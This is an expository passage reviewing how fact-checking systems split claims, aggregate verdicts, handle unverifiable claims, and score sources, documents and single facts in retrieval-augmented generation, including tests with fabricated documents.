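When a claim is separated from its text, it needs enough context restored to identify its subject, but extra details can make it harder to verify. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, use the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. A page about another athlete with the same name might support the claim that "Ann Jansson" won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Calling her "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" prevents this. If her birth date and club were added too, a good source could fail to support the claim just because it doesn't mention her birthday.

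Gunjal and Durrett used artificial evidence to test whether adding context to a claim can make it lose its support. For instance, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about a "compilation album", and they generated an article that confirmed the date without calling the album a compilation. About 10% of claims lost their support because of an unnecessary detail when the instruction was simply to add context, and about 2% did when the instruction was more restrictive. Because they designed the evidence to expose the problem, these rates show how often it could occur rather than its actual frequency.

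Replacing pronouns and adding descriptions may still leave a claim too vague to check. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out that a checkable claim also needs details such as a time period, a population and a measure. For example, "Unemployment fell to 3.8%" can be true of one country in one quarter and false almost everywhere else.

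Splitting can also remove the connection between two statements. Tran and colleagues instruct their program to turn "A because B" into A and B. "The website went offline because the database crashed" becomes two claims, and both can be true even if the crash did not cause the outage. This is an awkward weakness in a system whose main example is a causal claim. If the drug page had credited a patient's recovery to the wrong drug, or joined two true events with a false "because", the separate claims might all pass.

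FActScore's instructions caused a similar loss in one of Tran and colleagues' examples. The original claim was that a Facebook post "says" a series of photos shows the 1918 flu pandemic, and splitting it removed some of the emphasis on the post. A claim needs to make clear whether to check that somebody said something or that what they said is true. Magomere and colleagues try to prevent such losses by having their model identify causes, time order and attributions before it splits a sentence.

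The arrangement of a text can still mislead when every statement in it is true. Suppose a page reads, "Forty patients took Morvasil. Their hearing improved." If their hearing improved a month *before* they took the drug, both sentences are true, but the obvious inference that the drug helped is false. The MontageLie benchmark (2025) consists of deceptive stories made by rearranging true statements. A system that checks each statement alone would rate such a story as fully accurate, so the text also needs to be checked as a whole.

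### One score for twenty claims

Suppose the drug page makes nineteen claims that the evidence supports and one false claim, that patients can safely double the dose. Its FActScore would be 95%, which is too high for a page with such a dangerous error. The page should carry a warning instead.

The verdict on the same page can vary greatly with the rule. The second column shows the results if the twentieth claim is unverifiable instead of false.

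| Rule | 19 supported, 1 contradicted | 19 supported, 1 without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims supported | 95% | 95% |
| Share supported, leaving out claims without evidence | 95% | 100% |
| Majority vote | Supported | Supported |
| Every claim must have support | Not supported | Not supported |
| One contradiction refutes; otherwise one gap leaves the text undecided | Refuted | Undecided |

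The average also depends on how finely the program splits the text, which is another weakness. Gunjal and Durrett cite work in which different methods produced averages of 20 to 33 claims from the same biographies. A biography with one false claim would score 95% if split into 20 claims and 97% if split into 33. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a program could keep splitting "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" until it reached "California exists". Each trivial truth like this raises the score without making the rest of the text more reliable.

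Requiring support for every claim keeps true statements from making up for a false one, but small checking errors add up. If a checker correctly accepts each supported claim 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a page with twenty supported claims has a 67% chance of passing. At GauntletScore's average rate of 82%, the chance would be about 2%. For nine in ten such pages to pass, the checker would need to be right 99.5% of the time. This may be why the rule is more common for single sentences than for whole pages. The rule also rejects a page with a wrong approval date just as it rejects one with a dangerous dose.

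Human fact-checkers use labels such as "half true" for statements that are partly accurate. These labels can warn readers that a statement is misleading, but a label alone doesn't identify the faulty part. Kekatos and colleagues also note that fact-checking organisations use different scales, including one with six levels and another with five that ends in "uncheckable", and that there is no agreed way to convert between them.

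Researchers often merge these labels into two categories anyway. In the LIAR-PLUS test above, "half true" counted as supported and "barely true" as refuted. A model could therefore get full credit for accepting a political statement that fact-checkers had rated only half true.

A list of separate verdicts avoids these problems. A reader who asks about the drug's dose can see the verdict on the dose, regardless of what the page got right about the manufacturer. Judging the dose by the page's 95% score would mean trusting the source as a whole again, which brings back the difficulty of deciding whether the other nineteen claims are relevant.

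### Claims that no evidence settles

The rule for counting unverifiable claims can change the result more than the text's errors do. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked up to ten claims from each. For subjects with a Wikipedia page, the page supported 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims, contradicted 1.2%, and neither supported nor contradicted 30.5%.

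The articles are about 98% accurate if we leave out the unsettled claims and 68% accurate if we count them as false. Neither figure describes the articles well. Some of the unsettled claims are surely true, because one Wikipedia page can't contain everything about its subject, but nobody has grounds for saying that 98% of them are. Saeed and Razniewski report the shares of true, false and unsettled claims separately, so readers can see how much is uncertain.

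FActScore labels each claim only as supported or not supported, so it can't distinguish a claim that the evidence contradicts from one that the evidence doesn't mention. VeriScore lists only verifiable claims, but it counts a claim as verifiable if evidence could settle it, even if none does. The claim that a drug slows hearing loss would stay on the list, since a trial could test it. MIRAGE, the defence against altered passages, would let the claim through because nothing contradicts it.

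Dropping the hearing-loss claim is the worst option for a user who asked about hearing. It raises the page's score from 95% to 100%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the drug. The score then reflects only the nineteen supported claims, and a model that relies on it may accept the twentieth because of the other nineteen, even though the system was designed to judge each claim separately.

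Most experiments on splitting leave out claims that the evidence doesn't clearly settle. Tran and colleagues removed about a third of the FEVER test claims because the evidence was insufficient, and about 44% of PubHealth's because they were unproven or mixed. Akhter and colleagues excluded unverified rumours, 31% of their collection, when they scored whole claims. These experiments therefore show little about how splitting affects unverifiable claims, since the gains and losses come mostly from claims that evidence could settle.

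### When only some claims carry a warning

People may also find a claim more believable because a checker left it unmarked. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues added warnings to some news headlines saying that fact-checkers had disputed them. People who saw these warnings rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. Marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect, presumably because a missing warning no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check.

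The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), Clayton, Blair and colleagues found that "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags lowered belief in tagged headlines but did not measurably change belief in untagged ones.

It can be reasonable to treat a missing warning as evidence that a claim is true. Suppose a checker flags 77% of false claims and wrongly flags 18% of true ones, roughly GauntletScore's average rates if we treat "supported" as "true". A true claim is then about 3.6 times as likely as a false one to go unflagged. If the hearing-loss claim initially has a 10% probability of being true and the checker examines it without flagging it, that probability should rise to about 29%.

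But if the checker dropped the claim because it found no evidence, the missing warning is not evidence either way, and the probability should stay at 10%. The two cases look the same on the page, so a reader who assumes that the checker examined everything would give the claim almost three times the correct probability. If a note beside the claim read "no evidence found", the reader could tell which case applies.

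A language model that receives a partly checked page could make the same mistake. An experimenter could test this by keeping the hearing-loss claim unmarked and changing only the marks on the other nineteen claims. In one version none of them would be marked, in another all would be marked "confirmed", and in a third a few would be marked "false". The experimenter should also tell the model whether the checker examined the hearing-loss claim, because otherwise the model has to guess what the missing mark means.

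## Retrieval systems that score sources, documents or single facts

A system can't check a page's claim that a drug slows hearing loss if it has no evidence to check the claim against. It can still score the page as a whole and use that score to decide how far to trust the claim. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, did this at Google for 119 million web pages. They rated each page by whether its facts were correct, because signals such as the number of links to a page mostly measure popularity.

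### Estimating truth and accuracy together

Sixteen programs extracted 2.8 billion facts from the web. Each fact was a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Nobody could check that many by hand, so the method estimates which facts are true and which sources are accurate at the same time:

1. It gives every source the same starting accuracy, 80%.
2. For each question, such as Obama's nationality, it compares the values that different sources give and works out a probability for each, with more weight on accurate sources.
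3. It resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the facts that the source states.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

This method is circular, but it can reach good answers because many pages repeat the same facts. Pages that are right about Obama's nationality agree with each other, while wrong pages can give different answers. The results improved when Dong and colleagues replaced the uniform starting value of 80% with values based on Freebase, a public database of facts.

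The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the pages did, and a page shouldn't get a lower score because a program misread it. In one example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five programs read the eight pages and extract "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, so counting every extraction equally would produce a tie.

The method therefore first estimates what each page says. A reported fact is strong evidence that the page states it if the program rarely invents facts, and a missing one is strong evidence that the page doesn't if the program rarely misses them. Most of the false "Kenya" reports come from two poor programs, so the method gives those reports little weight. It then compares the four pages that say "USA" with the two that say "Kenya". If each page is 60% accurate, "USA" gets a probability of 99.5%.

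### A source's vote

Suppose a question has one true answer and n possible false ones. A source with accuracy A gives the true answer with probability A and any particular false answer with probability (1 − A)/n. Its vote for the answer it gives is the logarithm of the ratio between them:

vote = ln(nA / (1 − A))

The method adds up the votes that independent sources give each answer. To turn these totals into probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each total and divides by the sum of the results over all possible answers. An answer that no source gives has a total of 0, so it adds 1 to that sum.

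With ten possible false answers, a source that is 95% accurate has a vote of ln(190), or 5.2. A source that is 70% accurate has a vote of 3.15, so two of them that agree have a combined vote of 6.3 and outweigh the more accurate source.

| What the other sources say | Probability of the 95% source's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% |
| One 70% source gives a different answer | 85% |
| Two 70% sources give two different answers | 78% |
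| Two 70% sources agree on a different answer | 26% |

The last row assumes the two sources are independent. If one copied the other, there is only one vote against the claim. Dong and colleagues list copying among the problems they had not solved at web scale.

The first row applies regardless of the claim's content. The method treats all eleven answers as equally likely at the start, so an uncontested claim always gets a probability equal to its source's accuracy. The same is true of yes-or-no claims. By the Bayesian calculation in the first section, a claim that starts at 10% should reach only 68% when a 95% accurate source states it. The method gives it 95%, which is laundering, and no step in the method corrects this.

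The unsupported claim also doesn't lower its source's accuracy score. In step 3 it adds the source's own accuracy to the average, which leaves the average unchanged. Suppose that other pages clearly confirm 18 of the drug page's other claims and clearly refute one. The page's accuracy settles at 18/19, or 95%, and so does the probability of the hearing-loss claim. If other pages confirm all 19, both figures rise towards 100%. A false claim on an accurate page therefore keeps a high probability until another source contradicts it.

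### Which facts go into the score

Dong and colleagues partly answered the question of which past claims are relevant. Their method can treat each kind of fact on a page as a separate source, so a page's accuracy on birth dates doesn't affect its score for nationalities. But a source with fewer than five facts is too small to rate, and one version of the method merges it with others from the same website. A single claim about hearing would be merged this way, and could get a score based on claims about approval dates and doses.

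Easy facts can also inflate a score. Dong and colleagues manually checked 100 websites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Twelve of the other 15 had too few non-trivial facts. For example, most of the facts on a site about Hindi films stated that the films were in Hindi. The scores were still more informative than popularity in some cases. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, Google's link-based measure of popularity, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

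The larger automatic evaluation provides little evidence about unsupported claims. Dong and colleagues used Freebase and some simple rules to label 1.3 billion of the 2.8 billion facts true or false. They left out the rest, which include many of the facts for which a source's score matters most.

### Scoring sources for a language model

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to RAG. Its system asks a language model to answer a set of test questions from each source separately, then estimates each source's accuracy from how often its answers match the weighted majority. When a user asks a question, the most reliable sources with relevant information vote on the answer.

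With N sources, a source with accuracy w gets a weight of Nw − 1. Among nine sources, one that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 7.1. Two that are each right half the time have a combined weight of 7.0, so they can't quite outvote it. If only one source answers a question, its answer wins whatever its weight. In the smallest simulation, which has four sources that each cover 60% of the questions, about 15% of questions should get only one answer.

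Each simulated source also has the same chance of being right on every question, so the design makes its record a fair guide to its next answer. This may not hold for real sources.

Scoring sources by type takes less computation. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed number for its source type, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A peer-reviewed article with a similarity of 0.5 then scores 0.475 and ranks above a blog post with a similarity of 0.9, which scores 0.45.

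The test used 120 health documents and ten questions. The share of the top five results that were on topic rose from 48% to 72%, though this doesn't measure whether the results were true. Ten of the documents contained misleading medical claims and had low-trust labels. They took up 14 of the 50 top places with the source scores and 16 without them. For two questions, the reranking put more of these documents in the top five.

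When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave misleading documents more trusted labels, the reranking method had more trouble keeping those documents out of the results. This is a serious weakness here because a trusted source can still make a false claim. If a journal article makes one and a blog post corrects it, the reranking can push the correction out of the results, so the model never receives it.

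### Scoring documents by agreement

In *CrEst*, Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025) score each retrieved document by how similar it is to the others. They represent each document as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and imagine a perfectly true document somewhere among them. For documents i, j and k, with squared distances d between each pair, the estimated distance from document i to the true one is ½(d_ij + d_ik − d_jk). Documents with shorter estimated distances get higher scores.

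Suppose documents A and B are 2 apart and each is 6 from C. The estimated distance to the true document is 1 for A, 1 for B and 5 for C, so C scores a fifth as much as either A or B. The scores would be the same if A and B shared a mistake and C were right. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when most of the documents are unreliable.

The system then either tells the model how credible each document is or adjusts the model's attention to that document. The first method raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 2 to 7 points on four sets of short questions. Many of the low-scoring documents in such collections are off topic, so the gain may come more from relevance than from credibility.

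MIRAGE, the defence against altered passages, also relies on agreement, but it compares individual sentences. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers a model gives from each document alone. It keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, using search rank to break ties. A claim that appears in only one document doesn't contradict the others, so this method doesn't filter it out.

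### Turning down a document's influence

Removing documents with low credibility scores can also remove useful facts, so *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduces those documents' influence instead. As a language model writes, components called attention heads determine how much it draws on each part of the prompt. CrAM finds the heads that contribute most to wrong answers on a small set of examples, and in those heads multiplies the attention to each document by its credibility score.

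It first rescales the scores so that the best document gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Four documents rated 10, 9, 9 and 8 would get 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The one rated 8 would have no influence in those heads, despite being nearly as credible as the others.

With four Wikipedia passages, Llama3-8B answered 64.3% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions correctly. Adding one fabricated news story lowered this to 36.8%, and CrAM restored it to 64.4%. But Deng and colleagues supplied the correct credibility scores, 10 for every Wikipedia passage and 1 for every fabrication. The result shows that the model can use good scores, but it doesn't test whether a system can obtain them. CrAM also beat the other methods when GPT-3.5 assigned the scores.

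A document-level score applies to every sentence in the document. If one of the Wikipedia passages had contained a false claim, the passage would still have scored 10, and CrAM would have shifted attention towards the false claim along with the true ones.

### Scoring single facts

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, avoid this by scoring triples, much as claim decomposition checks small statements. One of their examples asks which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon could use as the basis for its mascot after Leo Harris made a handshake deal with Walt Disney. One Wikipedia passage describes the deal, another dates Donald Duck to 1934, and a fabricated document says that the deal was about Mickey Mouse. ReliableRAG handles the question in four steps:

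1. A language model turns each document into triples, such as (Donald Duck, creation year, 1934).
2. Another model rates each triple from 0 to 10. It considers whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them is right.
3. The system ranks the triples by a mixture of relevance to the question (40%) and credibility (60%).
4. A model links the best triples into short chains until it has enough to answer.

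The final prompt contains either the chosen triples or the documents they came from. Using only the triples lets the system include a true fact from a poor document without including the rest of it.

The tests use 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, three collections that require a model to combine facts from several documents. With ordinary RAG, one fabricated document lowered Llama3-8B's share of exactly correct answers from 49.9% to 19.3% on HotpotQA, from 23.5% to 12.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 18.9% to 3.3% on MuSiQue. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each method recovered. "Fixed" means the experimenters supplied scores of 10 and 1, as in CrAM, and "rated" means a language model produced the scores.

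| Method | HotpotQA, fixed | HotpotQA, rated | 2Wiki, fixed | 2Wiki, rated | MuSiQue, fixed | MuSiQue, rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document scores in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% | 30.7% | 23.4% | 20.1% | 15.3% |
| CrAM | 50.8% | 33.4% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 19.8% | 8.3% |
| ReliableRAG, triples | 53.4% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 29.9% | 29.1% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG, documents | 55.1% | 32.3% | 43.7% | 23.6% | 30.9% | 17.6% |

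ReliableRAG's lead is smaller in the "rated" columns, which are the realistic ones. On HotpotQA, it scores less than two points higher than the simple method of writing each document's score in the prompt. The "fixed" columns may not test fact scoring at all, because Jiang and colleagues describe fixed scores only for documents, so each triple presumably inherits its document's score.

The best evidence for scoring facts is in the last two rows. With rated scores, giving the model only the triples worked better on all three collections than giving it the documents they came from, by eight points on HotpotQA. Documents can contain false facts alongside good ones.

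Some of ReliableRAG's advantage comes from linking triples into chains. Jiang and colleagues also tried scoring whole documents by the same mixture of relevance and credibility, and scoring triples without linking them.

| Version, with fixed scores | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | 47.9% | 24.3% | 16.3% |
| Best 20 triples, no chains | 47.5% | 30.8% | 22.8% |
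| Triples with chains | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

On HotpotQA, switching from documents to triples made no difference until the system linked the triples into chains. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the chains accounted for more than two thirds of the improvement.

### More misinformation, and the facts inside it

Jiang and colleagues then raised the number of fabricated documents per question from one to three, all supporting the same wrong answer. With rated scores, CrAM and a method that removes low-scoring documents got much worse, while ReliableRAG's results fell only a little. With fixed scores, the version that passes on documents improved slightly on HotpotQA. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this version found correct facts inside the fabricated documents.

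A less impressive possibility is that more fabrications simply gave the model more mentions of the right answer. For example, the fabricated document about the Oregon mascot says that the character was Mickey Mouse and *not* Donald Duck, which is the right answer. Deng and colleagues noticed the same problem when CrAM sometimes did better with a fabricated document than ordinary RAG did without one. The fixed scores make this explanation more likely, because if every triple from a fabricated document has a credibility of 1, the scores can't distinguish the true triples from the false ones.

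Rating a single fact also seems to be harder than rating a document. A standard measure is the chance that an item from Wikipedia gets a higher score than one from a fabricated document, where 50% is no better than guessing. For the main rating model, it was 86% for whole documents but 67% for triples. Part of the drop doesn't reflect rating errors, since some triples from fabricated documents are true and deserve high scores. But triples are also harder to judge because splitting up a document removes context, such as a suspicious tone or an absurd detail, that can alert a reader to a plausible falsehood elsewhere in the text.

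### A false fact in a good source

ReliableRAG's fabricated documents are poor sources, so its experiments test whether a system can extract true facts from unreliable sources. Neither its experiments nor CrAM's include a false claim in a reliable source, the case in which a source's accuracy could mislead a model.

Three other systems come closer. Hwang and colleagues simulate sources that are right 90% of the time, so even good sources give some false answers. But they measure accuracy over all the questions, which doesn't show how often the system accepted those false answers. Shen and colleagues corrupt documents at different search ranks, and the damage is usually greater when the corrupted document is at the top. Their tie-breaking rule favours high-ranked documents, so it can favour a false one. But in these tests the whole document is corrupt, and its rank is the only reason to trust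 it.

The closest test is in CrEst. Adila and colleagues took passages that contained the correct answer to a question and replaced only that answer with another of the same kind, such as a different city. They altered 20% to 80% of the documents this way, and CrEst generally performed better than a rival method that asks the model to reason about which documents are useful.

It probably succeeded because intact passages about the same subject still gave the right answer. When few passages were corrupt, the intact ones were closer to one another than the corrupt ones were, but this difference shrank as the corruption spread. Changing one word in a long passage should barely move its embedding. If so, the passage's true sentences would keep its score high, even though it contained a false answer. The test can't confirm this, because Adila and colleagues didn't vary the accuracy of the surrounding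 sentences. They also counted a response as correct if it contained the right answer, even beside the false one.

### What fact scoring costs

Scoring by source type takes almost no computation, and scoring documents with a language model takes one rating per document. ReliableRAG needs 15 ratings for a document that yields 15 triples, and it must also extract the triples and build the chains. Shorter prompts save some of that computation later. On HotpotQA, the retrieved text in Llama3-8B's prompt averaged 156 tokens with triples and 580 with ordinary RAG. The system can also extract and rate triples in advance for a fixed collection, but not for web pages that a search returns only after the user asks a question.

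The bigger limitation is that ReliableRAG instructs the rating model to rely on its "internal knowledge", so a triple's credibility rating reflects what the model already believed. Hwang and colleagues object to this approach in CrAM, because retrieval is meant to supply what the model doesn't know. The objection applies at least as strongly to single facts, where the rating model has no surrounding text to use.

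The rating model has no basis for scoring the hearing-loss claim, and the scale has no option for "unknown". Suppose it gives the claim 5 out of 10 for credibility, and the claim's relevance to a question about hearing is 0.9. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the claim's total is 0.66. A correct approval date with a relevance of only 0.5 and full credibility gets 0.80. The one claim that addresses the question could rank below all nineteen that don't, only because the model had no information about it. A model that rated the claim 9 because it seemed plausible would rank it first, with no better evidence.

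The source's score is then the only real evidence left, so the system should not ignore it. Knowledge-Based Trust starts by treating every answer as equally likely. A system could combine the two kinds of score by starting instead with the model's rating of the claim as the probability, then adjusting it for the source's accuracy. It would still have to judge how far the source's record on other subjects applies to medical effects.
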